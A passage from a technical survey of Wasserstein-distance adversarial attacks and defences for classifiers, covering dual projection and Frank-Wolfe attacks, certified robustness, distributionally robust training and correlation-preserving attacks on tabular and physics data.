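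Their first attack is PGD with an exact projection, called dual projection. After a gradient step on the plan, the algorithm picks a multiplier ψ and subtracts ψ · C_ij from each entry. It then replaces each row with the nearest row of non-negative numbers that adds up to x_i, a standard operation that requires little more than sorting the row. The algorithm finds the right ψ by bisection, halving the range of possible values each time. It raises ψ if the resulting plan's transport cost is above the limit and lowers ψ if the cost is below it.

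For example, suppose all the mass of a two-pixel image is in the first pixel, the budget is 0.1, and a gradient step has changed the plan's first row from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5). With a penalty ψ on moving mass, the nearest valid row moves 0.25 − ψ/2 of the mass to the second pixel, or nothing once ψ reaches 0.5. The search for ψ starts with the range 0 to 3. At ψ = 0.375, the mass moved is 0.0625, which is under the budget, and at ψ = 0.1875 it is 0.156, which is over. After 15 halvings of the range, ψ is within 0.0001 of the correct value, 0.3.

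Fifteen rounds were usually enough on real images too, compared with 33 to 116 for projected Sinkhorn. Each round was also five to seven times faster on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with the graphics card used for the main experiments, partly because projected Sinkhorn spent about a quarter of its running time evaluating the Lambert function.

Their second attack uses the Frank-Wolfe method. At each step t, it approximates the model's error as a linear function of the plan and finds the allowed plan that maximizes this function. It then takes a weighted average of that plan and the current one, giving the plan it just found a weight of 2/(t + 1). The result needs no projection because an average of two allowed plans is also allowed.

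For a given penalty on moving mass, the linear problem is solved by sending all of each pixel's mass to the single best destination. At the optimal penalty, however, two destinations can tie. Any split between them then scores equally well, but a tiny rounding error can send all the mass to one of them and break the budget. Wu and colleagues fixed this by adding their own entropy term, which makes the split change smoothly with the penalty. A weight of γ = 0.001 worked across all their datasets, and each round ran two to three times faster than in dual projection.

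The table compares the attacks on ordinary models. It gives accuracies in per cent at the radii in the column headings.

| Attack | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 0.001 | CIFAR-10, 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9 | 98.9 | 94.8 | 94.8 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, 2019 settings | 96.5 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 85.7 |
| Projected Sinkhorn, less entropy | 95.2 | 58.2 | 89.9 | 65.6 |
| Dual projection | 63.4 | 1.4 | 30.3 | 3.4 |
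| Frank-Wolfe | 67.5 | 2.2 | 33.5 | 3.7 |

On CIFAR-10, dual projection at a radius of 0.005 reduced accuracy about as much as Wong and colleagues had reported for their attack at 0.1, a radius twenty times larger. Their attack also had an advantage in this comparison, because only the new attacks had to keep every pixel within the valid range. Wu and colleagues also produced the first Wasserstein adversarial examples on ImageNet. On 100 photographs, dual projection at a radius of 0.005 reduced the model's accuracy from 72% to 7%, while projected Sinkhorn reduced it to 38.1%.

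### Training against the stronger attacks

Adversarial training is only as good as the attack it uses. Wu and colleagues found an example of this when they compared three MNIST models: an ordinary one, one that Wong and colleagues had released after training it with projected Sinkhorn, and a new one trained with Frank-Wolfe at a radius of 0.3. Accuracies are in per cent.

| MNIST model | Sinkhorn attack, 0.1 | Dual projection, 0.1 | Sinkhorn attack, 0.3 | Dual projection, 0.3 |
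|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.5 | 63.4 | 78.0 | 1.4 |
| Trained with projected Sinkhorn | 95.0 | 1.1 | 90.5 | 0.6 |
| Trained with Frank-Wolfe | 94.9 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 |

Against the better attack at a radius of 0.1, the model trained with the 2019 method was much less robust than an undefended model. Wu and colleagues suggest that it had overfitted to projected Sinkhorn, learning to resist only the kinds of changes that attack makes. Hu and colleagues had suspected the same a few months earlier, when the 2019 model did better than their own against the 2019 attack at large radii but far worse against the stronger one.

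At a radius of 0.5 on MNIST, the Frank-Wolfe model kept an accuracy of at least 59.7% under all three attacks, compared with 0.6% for the 2019 model. The gain was smaller on CIFAR-10, from 41.2% to 56.8% at a radius of 0.005, the radius used in training. Accuracy on clean images changed little, falling about 1.5 percentage points on MNIST and rising about one on CIFAR-10. When Wu and colleagues tried to train on MNIST at radii of 0.4 and 0.5, training collapsed.

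Even the stronger attacks sometimes missed adversarial images within their radius. A larger ball contains every image in a smaller one, so a good attack should never do worse when its radius grows. Yet the accuracy of the 2019 MNIST model under Frank-Wolfe rose from 4.8% at a radius of 0.1 to 39.6% at 0.5. Wu and colleagues attributed this to the final correction that brings pixels back into the valid range, because without it accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew. In a milder case, the accuracy of Hu and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 model was 43% at a scaled radius of 200 and still about 43% at 1,600. Such a plateau may well mean that the attack had stopped finding better images and that the model is less robust than its accuracy suggests.

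### Whether the changes follow the shapes in an image

The perturbations that Wong and colleagues saw on MNIST looked like strokes, and those on CIFAR-10 similarly reflected the objects in the pictures. Wu and colleagues attribute these shapes to the approximate search, specifically to the entropy term, which favours spreading each pixel's mass evenly among its neighbours. Where neighbouring pixels are equally bright, the exchanges cancel out. At an edge, more mass flows from the bright side to the dark side than comes back, so the visible change follows the edge.

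The six-pixel image from the last section, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0), shows the effect. If a tenth of each pixel's mass moves to each of its neighbours, the first two pixels lose as much as they gain. The third drops from 0.33 to 0.30, and the fourth rises from 0 to 0.03. The image changes only at the boundary between light and dark, and the change does not depend on a classifier.

To test this explanation, Wu and colleagues raised the entropy weight γ in their Frank-Wolfe attack from 0.001 to 10. Outlines replaced the sparse changes, and on ImageNet they could make out dogs' faces in the perturbations. Some of Wong and colleagues' own results fit this explanation. As they increased the weight on the entropy term, their projected images became blurrier, until the attack could no longer find any adversarial examples.

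This seems to settle the cause, since changing one setting makes the shapes appear or disappear while the ball stays the same. Which kind of change people would find more natural is still unknown, because both groups argued from sample images and neither asked a panel of viewers. A faint blur along the edges of a dog does look more like a camera effect than a few displaced pixels do. Anyone who wants blurred changes could keep a heavy entropy term or limit the variance of the moves, as Hu and colleagues proposed. But much of the realism would then come from that added preference rather than from the Wasserstein distance, and a model that resists the blurred attacks may still fail against the sparse ones in the same ball.

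### Proving that no attack exists

The history of these attacks is a good argument for certificates, which are proofs that no input within a given distance of the original changes the model's prediction. Many methods for neural networks begin with an interval for each pixel, from its lowest to its highest possible value, and compute the resulting interval for every number inside the network. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case, the proof is complete.

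Wong and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that such intervals are uninformative for a Wasserstein ball. In the earlier example of 100 equally bright pixels and a radius of 0.01, emptying a single pixel uses the whole budget. But the intervals bound each pixel separately, so they allow every pixel to go black at once. A proof would therefore have to cover an entirely black image, which no classifier could recognise.

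Later that year, Levine and Feizi got around the problem by representing an image as a list of flows instead of pixel values. Each flow is the net mass that crosses one border between adjacent pixels when a fixed reference image is turned into the image being described. A 28-by-28 image has 1,512 such borders. Mass that moves three pixels to the right crosses three borders, so the sum of the absolute flows gives mass times distance, counted in steps along rows and columns. The smallest total flow that turns one image into another equals the Wasserstein distance between them. A limit on Wasserstein distance therefore becomes a limit on the L1 distance between lists of flows (the sum of the absolute differences), and researchers already knew how to give guarantees for L1.

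The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. To classify an image, the defender adds random noise to every flow, runs the classifier on 10,000 noisy copies and takes the most common answer. A small change to the flows can shift the vote only slightly, so a large majority can't flip. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, and let p be a lower bound, with 95% confidence, on how often the winning class comes up. The certified radius, converted to straight-line distance, is then:

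ρ = (σ / 4) · log( p / (1 − p) )

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the radius is 0.0132. Even if all 10,000 copies agreed, p would be about 0.9997 and the radius only about 0.02. More noise widens the radius for a given majority, but it also makes the copies harder to classify, which shrinks the majority. The best noise level balances these two effects. The median radius in the table is the largest distance at which at least half of the test images have a correct, certified prediction.

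| Dataset | Noise σ | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.71 | 0.0101 |
| MNIST | 0.01 | 97.98 | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 93.99 | 0.0095 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.01 | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.57 | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.65 | 0.000127 |

Adding noise directly to the pixels also gives a guarantee, because moving an amount of mass changes the L1 distance between two images by at most twice that amount. But on MNIST the best median radius from this method was 0.0062, less than half that from adding noise to the flows. Noise in the flows is easier for the classifier to handle because it changes the total brightness of a patch less. Flows between pixels within the patch leave the total unchanged, so only flows across its border matter. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, the variance of the total is 40σ² with noise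 in the flows and 100σ² with noise in the pixels.

The certified radii are still tiny. On CIFAR-10, the best median radius corresponds to moving about 0.02% of the image's mass by one pixel, at a clean accuracy of 77.57%. Levine and Feizi noted that on MNIST their smoothed model withstood the 2019 attack, projected Sinkhorn, up to radii about a hundred times larger than the certified ones. Some of this gap is probably because the attack is weak. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at a radius of 0.001, projected Sinkhorn only reduced accuracy to 93.0%, while dual projection reduced it to 30.3%. The true robustness of the smoothed models must lie between the certified radii and the larger radii measured with the 2019 attack.

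*A Framework for Verification of Wasserstein Adversarial Robustness* (Wegel, Assion and colleagues, 2021) shows how to certify robustness without random noise. Turning flows back into pixels takes only additions and subtractions, so the method merges this conversion into the first layer of a neural network and passes the new network to an existing L1 certifier. A refinement excludes flows that would produce negative pixels, so the proof doesn't have to cover impossible images. In an example with a linear classifier, this made the certified radius about 1.6 times larger.

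On 100 MNIST images and a small three-layer network, Wegel and colleagues certified radii about four times those of a smoothed model of similar accuracy. They don't expect this advantage to hold in general, because their certifier works poorly on deep networks, whereas smoothing treats the network as a black box and works at any depth. They also ran PGD on the flows, which took about 1/160 of the time of the 2019 projected Sinkhorn attack but needed perturbations about 1.2 times larger. They describe these tests as preliminary and did not compare their attack with the faster attacks of 2020.

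### Heartbeats and other data

For a time series, the running-total shortcut allows a simpler replacement for the projection. In their 2023 attack on ECG classifiers, Wang and colleagues clip the series to the L-infinity ball after each gradient step, then take further gradient steps to reduce the Wasserstein distance until it is within the limit. The result is inside the Wasserstein ball but may not be the nearest point in it, so the method may share some of projected Sinkhorn's weakness.

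The attack succeeded on up to 100% of the examples in ECG5000, a dataset with five classes, and on up to 62% and 74% in two datasets with two classes each. Causing any wrong answer is easier when there are more possible wrong answers, and the classes in ECG5000 also overlap more. These tests are small by the standards of image research. One of the two-class datasets has 100 test examples, and the other has 23 training examples.

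Wang and colleagues also report that their attack usually beat ordinary L-infinity PGD at the same scale of perturbation. To match the scales, they set the radius of PGD's L-infinity ball to the largest single change in any of the Wasserstein examples. But that ball contains all of the Wasserstein examples, so an ideal L-infinity attack would do at least as well. The result more likely means that the PGD baseline was weak, or that the Wasserstein limit guided the search towards effective perturbations. They base their claim that the altered heartbeats look more natural on a few plotted examples, including three picked at random, rather than on cardiologists' judgement.

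Wang and colleagues tried Wasserstein smoothing as a defence, but it helped little. It recovered some of the misclassified heartbeats when the changes were very small, but the benefit levelled off at a distance of about 0.06, where the altered curves they plotted were still hard to tell from the originals. With larger L-infinity limits, it recovered few at any distance. They suggest designing a flow representation specifically for time series.

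More recent work applies the Wasserstein distance to other kinds of input. *Certifying Robustness via Topological Representations* (2025) attacks classifiers of persistence diagrams, which summarise a shape as a set of points, each recording the scales at which a feature such as a hole appears and disappears. The attack moves these points, and may add new ones, to minimise the Wasserstein distance from the original diagram minus a multiple of the classifier's error. Because it has no fixed radius, it does not need to project onto a ball, but it must still correct any point whose feature would disappear before it appears.

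Other work from 2025 sets one Wasserstein budget for a whole dataset. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) trains models against attacks with this kind of budget, and *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* presents a stronger attack that can split each example's probability mass among several altered copies.

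## Wasserstein distance between whole datasets

In attacks on single images, the mass is brightness, which moves between pixels. For a whole dataset of N records, each record has a mass of 1/N, and changing a record moves its mass to a new point in the space of possible records. The Wasserstein distance between two datasets is then the smallest average change per record that turns one into the other.

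Most researchers use the L-infinity or L2 distance as the ground cost between two images, so a budget for the dataset has the same weaknesses as those norms. Most also make the cost infinite when the label changes, so an attacker can alter a picture of a cat but cannot relabel it as a dog.

### One budget for all inputs

A distributional threat model lets the attacker replace a dataset P with any dataset Q within a Wasserstein distance δ. The distance comes in different orders, written p:

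W_p(P, Q) = ( min over Π of Σ_ij Π_ij · d_ij^p )^(1/p)

Here d_ij is the distance from original record i to altered record j. At order 1, the budget limits the average distance that records move. At order 2, it limits the root mean square distance, which gives long moves more weight. At order infinity, it limits the longest move, so every record must stay within δ of its original. This is the ordinary per-input budget, and Mądry and colleagues' min-max training is this special case.

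Suppose a classifier labels four inputs correctly. They lie at distances of 0.5, 1.5, 2 and 6 from the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The budget is 1.

| Order | What the budget limits | Inputs fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Infinity | Each move is at most 1 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 2 | The squared moves average at most 1 | 2.375 of 4 (59%) |
| 1 | The moves average at most 1 | 3 of 4 (75%) |

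Under a per-input limit, the attacker can move only the input at 0.5 across the boundary, and the remaining 0.5 of its allowance can't be transferred to other inputs. At order 1, the moves may total 4, which is exactly enough for the three nearest inputs (0.5 + 1.5 + 2). At order 2, the squared moves may total 4. The two nearest inputs use 0.25 and 2.25, which leaves 1.5, but the third needs 4. The attacker can therefore move only 37.5% of the third input's mass across the boundary, which in practice would mean altering that input 37.5% of the time it comes up.

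An attacker always causes the most errors by moving the nearest inputs first. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, showed that at order 1 the attacker's problem is a fractional knapsack problem, which means filling a bag of limited capacity with the best-value goods, where the last item may be cut to fit. They also worked out the best classifier against such an attacker. With a very small budget, it makes the fewest errors on the unaltered data and, among classifiers that do so, leaves the widest gap between the boundary and the nearest correctly classified point. With a larger budget, it maximizes the average distance of the most exposed inputs from the boundary. In the example, a better classifier would have to raise the combined distance of the three nearest inputs above 4, and moving the fourth from 6 to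 60 would not help.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, point out that a ground cost of zero up to a distance ε and infinity beyond it also imposes a per-input budget. They use this link to optimal transport to study what happens when the data are only a random sample. Under certain conditions, the worst-case error measured on the sample is roughly normally distributed around its expected value, and the best attack on the sample approaches the best attack on the full population. Their theory assumes that the learner can choose any classifier, which no real neural network can do.

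A pooled budget suits a fraud ring with a fixed sum to spend across many applications. It also suits a developer who faces no attacker but expects future data to differ from the training data in unknown ways. Beyond these cases, it isn't obvious who would have one. An intruder who sends one altered file gains nothing from leaving other files alone, and an inspector who looks at one picture at a time will not excuse a large change just because the previous picture was untouched.

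### Training against the worst nearby dataset

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst dataset in the ball instead of the one at hand:

minimise over θ: the largest average loss of model θ on any Q with W(P, Q) ≤ δ

The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is, and θ stands for the model's parameters. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, were among the first to apply this idea to adversarial examples in neural networks. Searching over all datasets looks hopeless, but a duality result turns the inner problem into a separate search for each record:

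worst-case loss = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λ · B + average over z₀ of max over z of [ loss(z) − λ · c(z, z₀) ] }

B is the upper limit on the average of c(z, z₀), the transport cost of changing record z₀ into z. The multiplier λ replaces this limit with a penalty, so the attacker can consider each record separately and alter it as long as the increase in loss exceeds λc(z, z₀).

In the four-input example at order 1, let the loss be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and set λ to 0.5. Fooling the nearest input adds 1 to the loss and incurs a penalty of 0.25, for a net gain of 0.75. The net gain is 0.25 for the next input, 0 for the third and negative for the fourth, which therefore counts as 0. The formula gives 0.5 × 1 + (0.75 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.75, the same 75% as before.

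Sinha and colleagues fix λ in advance and train on the altered records that result. They usually take the squared distance as the cost. If λ is large enough compared with how sharply the loss curves, the quantity inside the square brackets has a single peak, and gradient ascent is sure to find it. This requires a smooth loss. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which has a kink at zero, finding the worst change is NP-hard. Training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial training. Every λ also gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, which is the certificate in the paper's title, because the true value is the minimum over all λ.

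Sinha and colleagues claim only small to moderate robustness, hence the "some" in their title, because a large penalty λ keeps the altered records close to the originals. A fixed λ also doesn't correspond to a budget chosen beforehand. As *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* points out, a given λ may suit one budget but be far from right for the one the user wants.

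### An attack that shares its budget

For several years, researchers used distributional threat models to justify new training methods but still tested the trained models with per-input attacks. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, introduced an attack that spends a shared budget. They avoid the price λ by estimating how the worst-case loss grows when the budget is small:

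worst-case loss ≈ ordinary loss + δ · Υ

At order 2 with the L-infinity distance, Υ is the root mean square of the images' gradient sizes over the whole dataset, where an image's gradient size is the sum of the absolute values in its gradient. The estimate also shows how to divide the budget among the images. The attack multiplies each image's usual PGD step, which is based on the sign of the gradient, by that image's gradient size divided by Υ. If a dataset has two images with gradient sizes 3 and 1, Υ is about 2.24, so the first takes a step 1.34 times the normal length and the second a step 0.45 times the normal length. A projection then brings the whole dataset back into the ball. At order infinity, the multiplier is always 1, so the method becomes PGD.

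The choice of loss mattered as much as the step. Standard losses keep growing after the model has made an error, so the attack wastes budget on images the model already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues use a loss that compares the correct class's score with the highest score among the other classes and stays at zero once the prediction is wrong. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of strong per-input attacks.

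| Attack | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, per input | 57.66 | 75.78 |
| Order 2, cross-entropy loss | 61.32 | 74.62 |
| Order 2, score-ratio loss | 79.00 | 78.69 |
| Order 2, the same loss set to zero after an error | 45.46 | 61.69 |

The order-2 ball contains every change the per-input limit allows, so a good attack should do at least as much damage within it. With the usual losses, attacks using the shared budget mostly did less damage. Only the modified loss produced the expected drop, which was 12 to 14 percentage points.

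The same estimate gives a quick forecast of accuracy under attack. For one common architecture, it took about half a second per 100 images, while AutoAttack took 401 seconds. The forecast is reliable only for small perturbation budgets. At 8/255, the supposed lower bound on accuracy exceeded the measured accuracy for some networks.

Bai and colleagues also derive guarantees for new data, since a wide enough ball around the training set will contain the true distribution. But the general bound they cite on the distance between a sample of N images and the distribution it came from shrinks only as N^(−1/n), where n is the number of features. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 features, so halving the bound would take 2^3072 times as many images. The bound shrinks faster under extra assumptions, but without them the guarantee has little practical value for images.

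### Fine-tuning, and a stronger attack

In 2025, the same group turned the attack into a training method in *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks*. The method extends TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that penalises a model when its prediction on an attacked image differs from its prediction on the clean one. The new method chooses the attacked images with a shared order-2 budget of 8/255.

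A shared budget is awkward in training, because the right step for one image depends on the gradients of all the others, which change with every update. The method therefore estimates Υ from a random tenth of the training set before each batch. It gives the batch a budget proportional to the batch's gradient sizes, then runs a 20-step attack within the batch. Training from scratch would still take a lot of computation, so the experiments started from five robust CIFAR-10 networks and fine-tuned them for up to 20 epochs (passes through the data) on the original images. The table shows accuracies before and after fine-tuning, in per cent.

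| Network and its original training data | Clean | Per-input attack | Order-2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, CIFAR-10 only | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| 2024, CIFAR-10 only | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| 2020, extra photographs | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| 2023 (a), 20 million synthetic images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
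| 2023 (b), 20 million synthetic images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the order-2 attack rose by 1.15 to 9.66 points for all five networks, while accuracy on clean images fell by 1 to 3.6 points. Per-input robustness improved only for the two networks that had been trained without extra data. It fell by 1.4 to 3.1 points for the other three, probably because fine-tuning on 40,000 images undid some of the benefit of training on larger datasets.

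These gains are provisional because the test used essentially the same attack as the training. Work on Wasserstein attacks against single images had already shown how misleading such tests can be. A stronger method, the Wasserstein distributional attack, soon appeared in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, first posted in 2025. The attack works in two stages.

1. The attack collects candidate points for each image. On CIFAR-10, it takes the three wrong classes with the highest scores and steps towards each until the prediction flips. It then halves the gap between the last correct point and the first wrong one eight times and keeps the nearest wrong point. Other attacks can also supply candidates.
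2. A linear program decides how much of each image's mass to send to each candidate. It maximises the share of errors while keeping the average cost within the budget.

The best solution needs at most N + 1 points for N images, so the attack splits at most one image between two destinations. In the four-input example at order 2, it splits the third input. With 10,000 test images, a single split changes the accuracy by no more than 0.01 points, so nearly all of the attack's advantage must come from better candidates and from allocating the budget to the right images. An ablation supports this, since adding the halving step to four other attacks lowered accuracy by 3 to 20 points on average at orders 1 and 2.

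The next table shows accuracy, in per cent, for one ResNet-18 network per dataset. It compares the lowest accuracy that any tested attack reached with the accuracy under Bai and colleagues' attack alone. The budget is 8/255 for the two CIFAR datasets (CIFAR-100 has 100 classes) and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | Clean | Per-input | Order 2, Bai and colleagues | Order 2, lowest | Order 1, lowest |
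|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 84.59 | 55.54 | 46.71 | 25.19 | 12.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 65.45 | 27.68 | 14.52 | 4.09 | 0.00 |
| ImageNet | 52.92 | 25.26 | 15.26 | 2.65 | 0.00 |

The attack is also fast, taking 4 minutes on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 104 for AutoAttack. It was also tested on two of the networks from the fine-tuning experiments, the ones trained on synthetic images. Before any fine-tuning, their order-2 accuracy was 53% and 52% under the older attack, but about 35% for both under the new one. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement from fine-tuning would remain under the stronger attack.

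The same work raises a problem for distributionally robust optimisation. Training needs a smooth loss such as cross-entropy, which depends on the model's confidence as well as its correctness. With ten classes, a correct prediction has a cross-entropy of nearly 2.30 if the true class scores barely higher than the other nine, which are tied. A wrong prediction has a cross-entropy of only about 0.69 if the true class scores just below one other class and the remaining eight have negligible scores. A model that is always barely right can therefore have a higher worst-case loss than one that is nearly always narrowly wrong. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* proves that this can happen at every order and every positive budget. In a test on CIFAR-10, one of eight comparison models had both higher accuracy under attack and higher worst-case cross-entropy than the reference model.

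### Moving records without waste

The search in Sinha and colleagues' method is reliable only when the penalty for changing records is high, but a high penalty weakens the attacker. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues, 2026) examines the lower penalties that people use in practice. At these penalties, the search objective for each record has several local peaks, and gradient ascent may climb the wrong one.

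They found that the best attack must be cyclically monotone, which means that exchanging destinations among the records cannot reduce the total squared distance moved. Otherwise, the attacker could produce the same altered dataset with a smaller total. Attacking each record separately often violates this condition. In one of their two-dimensional examples, gradient ascent moves the point (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and the point (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6. Swapping the destinations reduces the total to 28.0, almost a quarter less.

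One remedy, multi-start particle ascent, takes some gradient steps, then moves each record to whichever altered record in the batch gives it the best trade-off between higher loss and distance moved. The ascent resumes from there. The other remedy trains a second neural network to move the records. Brenier's theorem says that following the gradient of a convex function turns one smooth distribution into another with the least average squared distance moved. The second network is convex by construction, so its gradient never moves records by more average squared distance than is needed to produce the same altered dataset.

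Classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with AutoAttack at a per-input L2 limit of 0.5. Their accuracy was also measured on images with noise, blur and weather effects, averaged over five severity levels, and on CIFAR-10.1, a later collection of similar photographs. Accuracies are in per cent.

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack | Corrupted images | New photographs | Training time (s) |
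|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 0.20 | 81.92 | 87.12 | not given |
| Per-input adversarial training | 90.05 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 80.28 | 659 |
| Separate ascent for each record | 90.08 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 80.27 | 1,320 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 82.23 | 3,612 |
| Convex network | 91.41 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 82.56 | 4,037 |

Both remedies beat the older robust methods on every measure except time, taking about five to six times as long as per-input training. Neither sets a record, since the RobustBench models in Bai and colleagues' test averaged 75.78% at the same limit, but Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues left out the extra techniques that such models rely on. They present the results on new photographs as evidence of real generalisation, but ordinary training did better on those photographs by more than four points. The robust methods beat ordinary training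 only on heavily corrupted images.

Avoiding wasted transport cost may not fully explain the gains. One method in the comparison wasted seven times as much as separate ascent and still did slightly better against AutoAttack. Multi-start ascent also gives every record more chances to find a high peak, which would help even if transport cost didn't matter.

### Close datasets with unrealistic records

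Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues write that the geometry of the Wasserstein distance encodes which shifts in the data are plausible. A small distance means that the typical record has changed little, but a few records can still have changed a lot. In a ball of order p and radius δ, the share of records that move a distance D or more can be as high as (δ/D)^p. The L-infinity distance between two images with pixel values from 0 to 1 is never more than 1, so an order-1 budget of 8/255 allows an attacker to replace 3.1% of the images with anything. In a test set of 10,000 images, the attacker could replace 313 with pure static. With the same budget, that number falls to 9 at order 2 and to 0 at order infinity.

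An attacker who only wants errors would rarely use this freedom, because the same total change causes more errors when it goes to the inputs that need the least change to be misclassified. The distributional attack on CIFAR-10 searches only within 32/255 of each image. Even so, this is four times the usual per-input limit, and the largest changes are made to the images that the model classified most robustly.

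The ground cost can rule out some unrealistic changes. Sinha and colleagues note that an infinite cost can confine an attack to a small region of an image or to certain features, and it could also forbid any record that breaks a known rule. But a correlation is a property of the whole dataset, so a cost computed one record at a time can't preserve it unless it forbids any change to the features involved.

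For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 records and two yes/no columns that always agree. Ten records have 1 in both columns, and the other 990 have 0 in both, so the correlation between the columns is 1. An attacker changes the second column from 1 to 0 in those ten records and from 0 to 1 in ten others. Each column still contains ten 1s, and every value is still valid, but the correlation has dropped to −0.01. Twenty of the 1,000 records have moved a distance of 1, so the order-1 distance is 0.02, which is within a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031). At order 2, the same attack stays within that budget if each column is 1 in only 4 of every 10,000 records.

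Features that vary a lot across the dataset are safer. If two columns each have a standard deviation of 0.3, an attack with an order-2 budget of 8/255 can change their covariance by at most 0.02, compared with a largest possible covariance of 0.09. The protection is therefore weakest for rare events, which are often what intrusion and fraud detectors are built to find. An attacker who needs to preserve a particular correlation has to constrain it directly, as Bechtle and colleagues do with simulated particle collisions.

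## Preserving feature distributions and correlations

An attacker who knows which patterns in the data an inspector will check can limit how much those patterns change. One common check compares the marginal distributions, which are the distributions of single features. Another compares the correlation matrix, a table of the Pearson correlations between all pairs of features. A Pearson correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two features follow a straight line.

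Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) warned in *Exploring data correlation between feature pairs for generating constraint-based adversarial examples* that a defender could turn correlations between pairs of features into filtering rules. They proposed an attack that evades the filter by preserving those correlations. Much of the later work comes from particle physics, where researchers routinely check both feature distributions and correlations.

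### Two measures of change

To compare marginal distributions, researchers sort a feature's values into bins and work out the share of records in each bin. Let p_k be the share in bin k before the attack, q_k the share after it, and m_k the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon distance is:

D_JS = √( ½ Σ_k p_k · log(p_k / m_k) + ½ Σ_k q_k · log(q_k / m_k) )

With natural logarithms, the Jensen-Shannon distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83 for distributions that don't overlap. Suppose a feature has two bins with half the records in each, and an attack moves a tenth of all records from the second bin to the first. The shares change from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4), which gives a distance of 0.071. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, the Jensen-Shannon distance doesn't depend on how far the values moved. Moving records to a distant bin changes it no more than moving them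 to an equally full adjacent bin, and moving them within a bin doesn't change it.

For correlations, the usual measure is the relative Frobenius change. The Frobenius norm of a table is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The measure divides the norm of the difference between the two correlation matrices by the norm of the original matrix:

Δ_F = ‖C_altered − C_clean‖ / ‖C_clean‖

Two features with a correlation of 0.8 have a correlation matrix with two entries of 1 and two of 0.8, so its norm is √3.28, or 1.81. If the correlation falls to 0.7, the difference between the old and new matrices has two nonzero entries, both −0.1, and a norm of 0.141, which gives a Δ_F of 0.078. If the correlation falls to 0, Δ_F is 0.625. It stays below 1 even though the only correlation has disappeared, because the 1s on the diagonal increase the denominator but never change, so they add nothing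 to the numerator.

### Keeping the distributions, losing the correlations

*Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* introduced the Random Distribution Shuffle Attack (RDSA), which is designed to preserve only the marginal distributions. RDSA doesn't use gradients, so the attacker needs only query access to the model.

1. The attack sorts each feature's values across the whole dataset into fine bins and records how common each bin is.
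2. For the record under attack, it picks a set number of features at random.
3. It replaces the value of each picked feature with a random draw from that feature's bins, so common values come up more often.
4. It queries the model with the new record. If the prediction has changed, it stops. Otherwise it draws again, up to a limit of 100 attempts in the experiments.

Each new value is ordinary for its feature, but the attack draws each one independently, so the correlations between shuffled features shrink. They vanish when the attack shuffles every feature. In collision data this breaks physical laws, since conservation of energy ties a particle's mass to the momenta of the particles it decays into.

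The experiments covered six tasks. Two involved collisions, and the others were predicting rain in Australia, reading handwritten digits, recognising human activity from phone sensors and predicting deaths in intensive care. On all six, the fooling ratio, which this paper calculates only over inputs that the model first classified correctly, rose with the number of shuffled features. The average Jensen-Shannon distance was around 0.01 on the collision tasks and between 0.01 and 0.1 on the weather task. LowProFool, a gradient-based attack for tabular data, typically produced distances 2 to 10 times larger. PGD's changes were even easier to detect. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in High Energy Physics*, Saala used a chi-squared test on one of the collision tasks to check whether the clean and altered values of a feature could come from the same distribution, and the p-value was 0 at every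 PGD strength tried.

A high fooling ratio for RDSA is weak evidence that the model made mistakes. When the attack shuffles every feature, nothing of the original record remains, so there is no reason for the original label to apply to the new one. The attack also gets 100 attempts, so if a model assigns just 5% of random combinations to the other class, the attack will find one 99.4% of the time. Stopping at the first success can also slightly distort the marginal distributions, because the draws that change a prediction aren't typical.

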